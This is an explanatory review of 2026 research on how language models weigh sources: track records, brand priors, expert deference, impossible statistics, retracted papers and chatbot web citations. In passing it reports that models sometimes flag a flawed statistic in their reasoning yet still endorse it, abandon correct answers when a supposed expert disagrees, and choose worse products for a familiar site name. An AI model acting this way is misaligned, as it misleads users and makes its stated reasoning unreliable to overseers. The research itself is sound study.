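A track record is better evidence about a source than its type. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, October 2026) tested whether 13 models use track records, using 500 invented scenarios. In a typical scenario, two observers disagree about which cabinet holds a reference binder. One observer was right in seven of eight earlier cases that somebody checked, and the other was right in four.

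The researchers asked each model which observer had the better record. In a separate conversation, where the model couldn't see its previous answer, they asked which cabinet the evidence supported. They then swapped the two observers' records and asked again. If the model relies on the records, its choice of cabinet should change.

The effect of the swap is the share of scenarios in which a model chooses a cabinet when the better observer supports it, minus the share in which it chooses the same cabinet when the worse observer does. The table shows this effect for six models in the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column comes from a different set of questions, which tested whether it mattered if two reports were based on separate observations or a shared one.

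| Model | Recognised the better record | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of separate observations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

All six models could almost always identify the observer with the better record, but the effect of the records on their choices ranged from none to total. If the swap effect is *d*, written as a fraction, a model follows the better observer in (1 + *d*)/2 of its choices. That is 50% for Qwen3.8-27B (the same as if it ignored the records), 53% for GPT-5.4, about 67% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 100% for GPT-6 Sol.

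The few cases where a model misjudged the records don't explain the gap. When Zhang and colleagues counted only scenarios in which GPT-5.4 named the better observer both before and after the swap, the effect was still 6.3 points. However, recognising the better record is an easy task, and some models struggled with slightly harder versions. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, GPT-5.4 called their records equal only 4% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B, an older model, nearly always ranked unequal records correctly but gave both exact counts in only 55% of cases.

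### Influence isn't accuracy

Zhang and colleagues never decided which cabinet held the binder in these scenarios, so there was no correct answer to score, and GPT-6 Sol's 100 points don't mean that it was right every time. Even an observer who had been right seven times out of eight could be wrong about the binder.

If the observers' records are a fair guide to their future accuracy, their errors are unrelated, and one of the two must be right, the odds favour the better observer by (7/8 × 1/2) to (1/8 × 1/2), or 7 to 1. A model that always followed the better observer would then be right 87.5% of the time, one that ignored the records would be right half the time, and one with Claude Opus 4.7's swap effect would be right about 62% of the time. These estimates also assume that nothing else in the scenario favours either cabinet, but each scenario included a trusted record of where the binder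 was that morning, and a model might reasonably have given that some weight. Eight earlier cases are also a small sample for judging an observer's accuracy.

The models differed just as much in how they treated independence. GPT-5.4 changed its choice far more often than GPT-6 Sol when two reports turned out to rest on separate observations. But GPT-6 Sol did distinguish copied from separate evidence in another comparison, where its choices changed by 42.3 points depending on whether two messengers passed on the same observation or two separate ones. Its use of independence seems to depend on how the rest of the evidence is arranged. A model that relies heavily on track records in one arrangement could therefore count copies as separate evidence in another.

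Some models also responded to things that aren't evidence. Changing the order of the paragraphs moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.2.

The comparison between companies isn't entirely fair because the Qwen models ran without step-by-step reasoning, while the commercial models used their providers' usual settings. Part of GPT-6 Sol's advantage may therefore come from reasoning about the records. Newer models weren't always more responsive. Qwen3.8-27B had a swap effect of zero, compared with 4 points for its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B.

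When a scenario included a trusted check of where the binder was at the time in question, all six models answered correctly at least 96% of the time, so a benchmark of only such questions would show almost no difference between them.

### Reminders and rules

If a model knows which source has the better record but doesn't use it, a reminder might help. Zhang and colleagues tried several on three Qwen models, using all 500 scenarios. They added either irrelevant text, a restatement of the relevant facts, the same facts arranged as a ledger, or the ledger followed by a rule. The rule told the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events happened. It didn't say which source to believe. These are the effects of swapping the records, in points, for the two larger models:

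| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts as a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating facts already in the scenario made a substantial difference, and the rule made a much larger one. Arranging the facts as a ledger added little on its own. With the rule, both models sided with the better observer about 82% of the time, up from 51% or 52% originally.

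This is useful for a company that wants its chatbot to consider track records, but it also makes judgement harder to distinguish from obedience. The models still had to work out which source was better, and they could do that before anyone gave them the rule. But they relied on that assessment mainly after someone told them it should count.

The same text didn't work on every model. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of the three, never had a swap effect above 0.6 points, although the rule made it respond more to whether reports came from separate observations. As a side effect, the rule made Qwen3.5-27B less responsive to when events happened. Nobody has yet shown that these results hold for models from other developers.

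### Well-known names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories, research papers or product listings that had the same content but named different real sources. The models, which included GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, were small even by the standards of early 2026. The larger ones had stronger preferences and tended to prefer the same sources as each other.

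Some of the preferences varied sensibly by subject. The models chose a paper labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when it was about health, but only 19% of the time when it was about computer vision. They chose Best Buy, an American electronics chain, 97% of the time for electronics and 51% of the time for groceries. A single trust score for each source couldn't produce this pattern. We would want the same pattern from someone who knows what each source is good at.

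But these preferences didn't always carry over when the same source appeared under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but 53% of the time under its account name, @apfactcheck. Preferences generally did carry over when the alternative name looked like the original, so an impostor with a similar name could benefit from a reputation it hasn't earned.

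Khan and colleagues also replaced the names with credentials. The models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. They were much less consistent about follower counts. They also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the text gave the number of years or the founding date, although both give the same information.

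In a more realistic test, the models chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often when they carried those outlets' names. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

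Other instructions worked better. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to choose among Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest one 48.4% of the time. Telling it to focus on price raised this to 70%. It may be easier for a model to give weight to something visible, such as a price, than to ignore a reputation. But the sellers were also mostly unknown, so the model had no strong bias about them to overcome.

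### When the name beats the better product

A preference for one source matters most when another source has something better. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models worked as agents, running their own web searches and choosing from the results, and handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers.

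The researchers compared items from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated the search results so that each item appeared in every position. Every model preferred some sites and avoided others. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar shop. Ten favoured Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

They then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases where an agent chose exactly one of the two. When the worse match came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it tended to avoid, agents chose the worse match a median of 68% of the time. The median was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral.

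These numbers probably overstate the influence of the name. Song and colleagues used the same runs to classify sites as preferred or avoided and to measure the gap between them, so some of the gap follows from the classification. Another AI model judged which requirements an item met from only a title and a short extract, so a hotel that seemed to lack parking may have had parking that neither mentioned.

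A separate experiment avoids both problems and shows that the site name directly affects the choice. The researchers kept the text of two items fixed and swapped the site names. In every model and every kind of search, the same item did better under the preferred name, by 2.5 to 64.7 points. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the difference was 27 points for products, 20 for hotels and 14 for papers.

One reason is that agents use a site's reputation to fill gaps. When a request set a price limit and a listing gave no price, some agents reasoned that their preferred shop was usually cheap, which is a fair guess. But when Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both listings, the preference shrank by only 3 to 28 points across the five models they tested, and most of it usually remained. Qwen3.5-27B still chose the preferred shop about 94% of the time.

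Telling the agents that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices barely changed their preference, but telling them that the other shop was usually cheap reduced it by 7 to 23 points. The second statement corrects one assumption by adding another that could easily be false, and it works only if someone already knows which shop the model undervalues.

### How training can create a preference

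Song and colleagues also created a new preference in three small models. They trained the models on 5,000 pairs of products, rewarding them for choosing the product that better met a request. Each product carried the name of one of two invented shops. In one version of the training, the first shop's name was on the better product in 80% of the pairs.

After training, the models chose between products that met the request equally well. They picked the first shop 70% to 75% of the time, up from about half before training. When its name had been on the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, they picked it 25% to 29% of the time. When the shops had been equally good in training, they still picked it close to 50% of the time.

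These models learned a real pattern in their training data and then applied it where it no longer helped. This led them to prefer a shop, although nobody had rewarded them for doing so. The same process could explain preferences for real sources, though this experiment doesn't prove it. In a related test, training on balanced examples almost eliminated the three models' existing preference for Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress.

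### Experts who are usually wrong

Testing whether deferring to a source helps requires questions with known answers. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) used 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, nearly all with an extract containing the evidence needed to answer them. After a model answered, another assistant gave the opposite answer. The model was either told that this assistant specialised in the subject or told nothing about it.

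Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers that the model then changes, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it changes. Changing answers helps only if it corrects more than it spoils:

(1 − *a*)*b* > *ah*, or *b*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If the model is right 90% of the time at first, it has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one for the changes to improve its accuracy. In one version of the test, where the expert also gave a short argument, GPT-4o mini was right 91.8% of the time at first, then changed 70% of its wrong answers and 27.7% of its right ones. At those rates, over 1,000 questions, it would correct about 57 wrong answers and make about 254 right answers wrong.

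When a source labelled as an expert disagreed without giving an argument, the five older models in the main test lost 1.9 to 16.1 points of accuracy. Among four newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra lost 8.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 rarely changed its answer and was the only one of the nine models whose accuracy didn't fall. Most of the loss came from the disagreement itself, and the word "specialised" had a smaller effect. When the arguments were identical, three older models changed their answers 4 to 6 points more often if the source was labelled as an expert, and the four newer models did so 2 points more often on average.

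The experiment put deference at a disadvantage because its supposed experts always contradicted the model, so they were right only when the model was wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, such an "expert" is right 10% of the time. Deferring to real specialists might well have helped, but models often can't check credentials outside the laboratory either.

### Discernment or a learned prior?

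The preference for reputable sources looks mostly like a learned prior, an expectation the model already has about a source. The strongest evidence is that models favour government agencies that don't exist, that a familiar name can lose its effect when written differently, and that training can give a model the same kind of preference for a meaningless name.

Relying on such a prior can be reasonable, and a model's priors can be detailed, as the preferences that varied with the subject show. A prior becomes part of discernment if the model revises it in response to evidence about the source, and results on this are mixed. Guo and colleagues found that small models still moved slightly towards an answer after learning that its source was malicious, or after a warning not to trust it. GPT-6 Sol followed the observer with the better track record every time, but neither observer had an existing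 reputation, so we don't know whether it would do the same if a famous source had the worse record.

A test could separate the two by giving reputable sources bad records and obscure sources good ones. Suppose a model expects a government site to be right 90% of the time and a social media account 60%, and holds each expectation as firmly as if it had already checked ten claims. It then sees 20 more checked claims from each. The government site gets 10 right and the account gets 18. The model's estimates should become:

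- government site: (9 + 10) / 30 = 63%
- social media account: (6 + 18) / 30 = 80%

The model should now believe the account when the two disagree. If it had seen only two claims from each, with the government site right once and the account right both times, the estimates would be 83% for the site and 67% for the account, and the model should still believe the site. A model that relies only on reputation would never switch, and one that uses only the latest record would switch too early. Researchers could vary the number of checked claims to measure how much evidence it takes to make the model switch.

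The questions would need known answers so that researchers could measure accuracy as well as influence. They should also vary in difficulty, because the value of a source depends on what the model already knows. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gave nine models references that were wrong but close to the truth. Such a reference raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on questions the model almost always got wrong alone, but lowered it to 40.8% on questions the model would always have got right. No rule based only on the source was best for any of the models.

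The instructions shouldn't mention track records, or the test would again partly measure how well models follow instructions. Each record should also appear under both names, so that researchers can separate the effect of the name from that of the record. Repeating the test with real and invented agencies would show how much more evidence it takes to overturn trust in a familiar name.

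## Can models tell sound evidence from evidence that only looks sound?

A source can also give evidence for its claim, so a model doesn't have to rely on the source's name or record. If the islanders' page explained that a volunteer had noted every winter sailing for three years, readers would have a good reason to believe its ferry times. But a site that had never checked a sailing could publish the same sentence. Statistics are sometimes easier to assess, because invented ones may be inconsistent.

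In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) ran more than a million trials to test whether models notice this. Their main results cover six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and the open-weight models Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. All six are older than the leading models of December 2026.

### An impossible statistic in a group chat

In each trial, a model read an invented workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same number, then gave its own estimate. In one version, a venture capital firm wants to know what share of a company's customers stay with it. A senior partner says 85%, a bank says 82%, and one of the company's customers says 80%, but the firm's own analyst says 49%. The other two versions were about the return on an advertising campaign and the share of a county's population with a disease.

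The researchers presented the analyst's figure in six ways:

- a bare claim
- a suitable method (18 months of data on 2,400 customer accounts), without statistics
- the same method with valid statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 52%
- the same method with impossible statistics, such as an interval of 48.97% to 49.03%
- technical jargon that didn't suit the problem, with a statistic
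- the same jargon without a statistic

A confidence interval describes how precise an estimate is. With 2,400 accounts, it should run from about 47% to 51%. An interval as narrow as the impossible one would take more than 10 million accounts.

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence by how far the model's estimate moved from the average of the other sources towards the analyst's figure:

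influence = (model's estimate − others' average) / (analyst's estimate − others' average)

The others' average here is 82.3%. If the model answers 60%, the analyst's influence is (60 − 82.3) / (49 − 82.3) = 0.67. A model that ignored the analyst would score 0, and one that adopted the analyst's figure would score 1.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a suitable method greatly increased the analyst's influence, and valid statistics increased it further. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones. For example, if the method gave an influence of 0.5 and valid statistics raised it to 0.6, impossible statistics would raise it to about 0.57. They should have added nothing, and might have made a suspicious reader trust the analyst less.

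The unsuitable jargon gave the analyst little more influence than a bare claim, which suggests the models weren't simply responding to technical words. OLMo was a partial exception. When the researchers asked it to name the most credible source instead of giving an estimate, it chose the analyst 78% of the time when the analyst used the jargon and a statistic, and 9% of the time when the analyst made a bare claim.

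Conflicts of interest, which Goldman considered useful evidence for a layperson, had almost no effect on the analyst's influence. Disclosing them changed it by 0.018 on average, while adding a suitable method and valid statistics to a bare claim changed it by 0.445. But the disclosures were easy to miss. In one, the analyst hints at a personal stake in the deal by mentioning having used the same model when "I sourced them".

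### Reviewing the claim alone

The researchers also showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked it, as a statistical reviewer, to look for problems. These are the shares of reviews that identified the specific flaw in the impossible statistics:

| Model | Interval too narrow (venture capital) | P-value too small (marketing) | Correlation too high (public health) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 15% | 96% |
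| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 7% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23% | 20% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 1% | 93% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 97% | 0% | 75% |

The models' failure to spot the marketing flaw is partly excusable. The analyst reported a p-value of 0.00003, meaning a 0.003% chance of getting a result at least this strong if the advertising had no effect. A permutation test couldn't give a value that low. It compares the real division of areas into groups with all the other possible divisions, and there are only 3,432 ways to divide the experiment's 14 areas into two groups of seven. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. But the message doesn't identify the analyst's test as a permutation test, and other tests can give smaller values.

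The public health flaw was a correlation of 0.97, while the highest published figure for this kind of data is about 0.87. A correlation that high is implausible but not strictly impossible, and a reader needs specialist knowledge to notice the problem.

These scores may also overstate the models' ability. When told to review, all six models also criticised every valid claim, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that found the specific flaw. Unlike the chat task, the reviewing task removed the other sources and told the model to look for problems. A model might have missed the same flaw in a message on its own if told only to give an estimate.

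### Some models did discount the impossible interval

The 74% average hides a large difference between the three fields. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, which would be 25% if the model treated them all equally. In the venture capital case, the shares were:

| Model | Method only | Method and valid statistics | Method and impossible statistics |
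|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 35% | 65% | 51% |

The impossible interval added nothing to the method for Opus and Sonnet, and almost nothing for GPT-5.4. A sensible reader would respond in roughly the same way. These figures include chats in which other sources agreed with the analyst, so they aren't directly comparable with the 74%. The models' choices of the most credible source fit the same pattern. In the venture capital case, Opus chose the analyst 98% of the time when the interval was valid and 52% of the time when it was impossible.

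In the other two fields, every model gave the analyst at least as large a share when the statistics were impossible as when they were valid. This is unsurprising for marketing, because the models rarely recognised the flaw even when reviewing it in isolation. The public health results are the best evidence that models failed to act on flaws they could detect. Five of the six models usually identified the excessive correlation when reviewing it alone, but all six gave the analyst more influence with a correlation of 0.97 than with the valid 0.71. A higher correlation would deserve more trust if it were believable, so the models apparently accepted the 0.97 as real.

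### Noticing the flaw and trusting the source anyway

The researchers could read the reasoning of five of the models. In the venture capital case, this reasoning included doubts about the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of trials, depending on the model. In those trials, the models still endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time. In the other two fields, doubts about the statistic appeared in at most about 6% of trials.

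In one trial, Sonnet called the analyst's interval of 48.97% to 49.03% suspicious. It still estimated 52% to 55%, which is more than 80% of the way from the others' average to the analyst's figure.

That could be reasonable. The analyst may have made a mistake only in calculating the interval, and data on 2,400 accounts could still be better evidence than a partner's impression. But Sonnet would then have reason to treat the analyst as if the message had contained no interval. The reasoning figures are also approximate, because another model classified the reasoning. When one of the researchers independently classified 100 examples, the researcher and the classifying model disagreed on 19 about whether the tested model had questioned the statistic.

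Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap with track records, which models could recognise without using them to make a choice. Step-by-step reasoning didn't close the gap here. Four of the models could run with or without it, and the overall pattern appeared both ways.

### Does telling a model to check the numbers help?

Pradhan and Goley tried three extra instructions in chats where the analyst disagreed with everyone else. Telling the models to evaluate all sources critically didn't help. Telling them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent reduced the influence of impossible statistics in all six models, though only slightly in Haiku and Qwen. It also reduced the influence of valid statistics.

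The third instruction was a checklist of the exact tests needed: whether the precision fitted the sample size, whether a correlation exceeded known limits, and whether the method suited the study. It told the models to give less weight to any source that failed. These are the analyst's influence scores with and without the checklist:

| Model | Impossible statistics, no checklist | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
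|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

With the checklist, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 trusted impossible statistics much less, but they also trusted valid ones less. Haiku's treatment of impossible statistics barely changed, while Qwen and OLMo gave them more influence. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism instead of selective judgement.

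The checklist did help the models distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones. The gap between the two widened in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus and from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4. However, the checklist also reduced the honest analyst's influence in three of the models. The test itself may explain some of that loss. The researchers estimated that the limit for the public health correlation was between 0.62 and 0.75, so careful checking could also have led a model to discount the "valid" figure of 0.71.

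A company couldn't rely on such a checklist in practice, because it would need to know in advance which flaws to expect.

### What happens inside the models

Pradhan and Goley also examined two of the open-weight models, Qwen and OLMo, using *probes*. A probe is a simple program trained to detect something in a model's internal activity, such as whether the text the model has just read contains a valid statistic. They trained the probes on one field, tested them on another, and scored them on the discrimination measure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

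A probe for whether the analyst's method was suitable scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe for whether the statistics were valid scored 0.87 and 0.88 when the models read the analyst's message alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 when they read the whole chat. The researchers think the models detect invalid statistics in isolation but suppress this signal when they combine several sources.

The probes don't fully support that explanation. For the message on its own, the researchers counted a probe that was always wrong as perfect, since its answers could be reversed. Several of the public health probes were always wrong about the other fields. They may have picked up something superficial, such as how the numbers were written, that accompanied valid statistics in one field and invalid ones in another. When the researchers trained and tested a probe within venture capital alone, it scored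 0.995 in OLMo even with the whole chat. So OLMo's activity still contained information that separated the impossible interval from the valid one, though the other probes didn't find a signal that worked across fields.

Even when a probe finds information in a model, the model may not use it. A probe can also miss information that is present in a form it can't detect.

Another experiment tested more directly how Qwen used the analyst's evidence. The researchers scrambled the model's internal representation of that evidence, then restored it one layer at a time and measured how much the estimate recovered. The results were nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics, which suggests that Qwen processed both in much the same way. But the test left out the model's step-by-step reasoning, so it doesn't show what happens when a model notices a flaw and uses the evidence anyway.

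The problem may begin in training. Published statistics are almost always consistent with the studies they come from, so checking them would rarely help a model learn to predict published text. Pradhan and Goley compared four versions of OLMo from successive stages of later training. The difference in influence between suitable methods and unsuitable jargon grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

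### Three scenarios and no calculator

The million trials cover only three scenarios, each with one type of impossible statistic. The researchers varied the names, the other sources' opinions and a few other details. The results are therefore precise for those cases but don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. The chats also had no correct answer, so the experiment measured influence rather than accuracy.

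None of the models could run code or contact the analyst. When Opus reviewed the message alone, it worked out roughly how wide the interval should have been, and a short program could do the same for every interval in a chat. This check would catch the venture capital flaw, but it would catch the public health flaw only if the system also looked up which correlations are realistic.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on later models. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Sol. They varied the quality of each observer's evidence by making part of an identifying label unreadable, for example in a photograph. This changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 4.8 points, and the largest effect in any model was about 15 points. But a partly unreadable label is a much milder defect than an impossible statistic, so a small effect might be reasonable.

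Models may also check some claims more carefully than others. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tested models that audited computer code using another program's findings, which they could check against the code itself. The models tended to check false warnings but accept false reassurance. In a security audit, accepting false reassurance is the worse error because it leaves a vulnerability in place, while a false warning only wastes some time.

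### Relevance before references

An earlier experiment had found that models' assessments of evidence didn't match their use of it. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to controversial questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and recorded which answer it gave. A passage's win rate was the share of these trials in which the model gave that passage's answer, across at least five opposing passages. The models were LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude v1 Instant, all now several generations old.

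Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a single passage was, from 1 to 5, and the ratings were only weakly related to the passage's win rate. The win rate was more strongly related to how closely the passage matched the question, though this was less clear for GPT-4. Adding a line at the top saying the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, though the line contained no evidence. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more neutral tone either didn't help or lowered the win rate.

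Wan and colleagues contrast the models with people, who consider references and tone when judging credibility. But in this experiment a language model had added the references without changing the pages' claims, so ignoring them may have been the better response. The models' response to the added line is harder to defend, and website owners could easily exploit it. The researchers had also removed each page's address and date, so the models had little information about the source.

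### False advice in hospital notes

Medical text provides a test with correct answers. In a 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave models three kinds of text containing false medical claims: 140 examples of misinformation from social media, 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians, and a set of real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation added by two physicians. One note, described in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, recommended drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, and several models accepted this advice.

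The Straits Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* describes a test of whether 20 models could identify incorrect or invented medical information. The models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall, almost 47% of those in hospital notes and 9% of those from Reddit. OpenAI's GPT models did best, and the worst model accepted 63.6%.

Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The comparison between hospital notes and Reddit posts can't establish this, because the two contained different claims. The Reddit posts repeated common health rumours, and the models' training data probably included debunkings of many of them. The false recommendations that physicians wrote for the hospital notes were new and may have been harder to spot. The short clinical scenarios also count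 against Klang's explanation. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that models accepted few of the false claims in these scenarios, although physicians had written them too. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to put the same false claim into both a hospital note and a Reddit post.

Omar and colleagues isolated the effect of how a user presents a claim by keeping the text fixed and changing the prompt. Overall, models accepted more false claims when the prompt appealed to authority, for example by having a senior clinician endorse the recommendation. When the prompt appealed to popularity, acceptance of false claims fell to about one in eight. Larger models generally did better. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than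 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%.

### Retracted papers

Journals sometimes retract a paper after discovering fraud or a serious mistake. The paper usually looks as professional as any other, so a reader has to know about the retraction or look it up.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models without web access on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. For 125 of the papers, none of the three recognised the retraction. The models often explained that nothing in the title or abstract mentioned a retraction, which suggests that they relied on the text rather than on what they had learned in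 training.

False alarms were rare. Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 papers from eight journals, almost none of them retracted, and found 28 false claims of retraction in nearly 49,000 usable answers based on titles and abstracts. Even so, retractions may be so rare that most of a model's warnings are wrong. If journals had retracted 100 of 100,000 papers, GPT OSS would, at these rates, correctly flag 18 of the retracted papers and wrongly flag nearly 60 others.

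The models were much worse at judging the papers' contents. When Thelwall asked whether a paper contained clear errors in its research methods, all three reported errors in most papers. Gemma reported them in at least 97% of the papers from every journal. Thelwall checked some of the reported errors and judged them wrong, trivial or possibly correct. A reviewer who criticises nearly everything has the same weakness as Ann, who gave every claim the same score. Pradhan and Goley's models behaved similarly when they criticised every valid claim.

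Products that people use have also done poorly. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* tested nine free AI tools, and the best, ChatGPT 5, handled only 8 of 15 retracted papers correctly. Three tools marketed for scientific work, Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, never gave a fully correct set of answers.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested models on 93 questions based on retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted work in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. ChatGPT was also the best at finding the specific paper behind each question, so DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers because it didn't find them, not because it recognised the retractions.

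Software could check each paper against a public list of retractions, such as Retraction Watch's, before a model reads the paper. This would be far more dependable than relying on the model to recall retractions, but it wouldn't catch flawed papers that no journal has retracted.

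## How do AI assistants treat unreliable sources on the open web?

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the documents that a model read. An assistant with web search has to find its own, and some people write web pages to mislead it.

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tested ChatGPT (with GPT-4o and GPT-5), Perplexity and Qwen Chat in the second half of 2025. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They reworded the claims so that a search was less likely to lead straight to the original fact-check, then put each one to each assistant in six ways, three as a user who wanted to check the claim and three as a user who already believed it and wanted confirmation.

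The researchers scored the cited sites mainly with MBFC's expert ratings. They counted government and research sites as credible and social media as mixed, and left out unrated sites.

They also measured *groundedness*, the share of an answer's factual statements that the cited pages support. Llama 3.3 70B split each answer into single statements. For each statement, software found the five most relevant passages in the cited pages, and Llama judged whether those passages supported it.

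| Assistant | Credible sites | Non-credible sites | Sources per conversation | Conversations citing disinformation | Statements supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 86% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% | 74% |

Bad sites were a tiny share of the citations, but GPT-5 still cited disinformation in about one conversation in seven. This is partly because it cited more than three times as many sources as Perplexity, so it had more chances to include a bad one.

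An assistant may have a good reason to link to a propaganda outlet, such as showing where a rumour started. The groundedness scores are reassuring because non-credible sites supported only about 1% or less of every assistant's statements. Qwen Chat rarely cited non-credible sites, but when an answer did, such sites supported around 60% of its factual statements.

The four assistants cited disinformation sources about 130 times on the war in Ukraine, one of the worst topics, and roughly three quarters of those citations were to Russian propaganda outlets. GPT-4o cited non-credible sites slightly more often for users who believed a claim (2.7%) than for users who were checking it (1.8%), but the margins of error overlap.

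GPT-5 switched to step-by-step reasoning in 58 of its 600 conversations. In those, 86% of the sites it cited were credible, compared with 70% in the rest. Vykopal and colleagues think reasoning may improve the choice of sources. But GPT-5 switched automatically, so it may have reasoned about claims that already had more credible sources available.

This was also a fairly easy test, because every claim had a published fact-check. Fact-checking sites made up between 16% and 35% of each assistant's citations. On local issues, where good sources are harder to find, credible sites supported only 53% of Qwen Chat's statements.

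### Where a bad citation comes from

Suppose the travel company's chatbot cites an abandoned timetable page. The search may have returned nothing better, or it may also have returned the ferry operator's page and the model selected the wrong one. The model may have treated the abandoned page as accurate, or cited it only as an example of outdated information. It may even have assessed the page as doubtful without warning the customer.

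The company would need a different repair in each case, so it helps to know which one happened. Audits often can't say. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a Forum AI study in which four chatbots' answers about elections failed "on accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. That figure combines three faults, so it could describe chatbots that get their facts wrong or chatbots that get them right from poor sources. (Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error.)

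Vykopal and colleagues examined how assistants choose sources separately from how they use them. But they analysed only the pages cited, not the search results that the assistants left out, so they could not tell a poor search from a poor selection.

### A disease that doesn't exist

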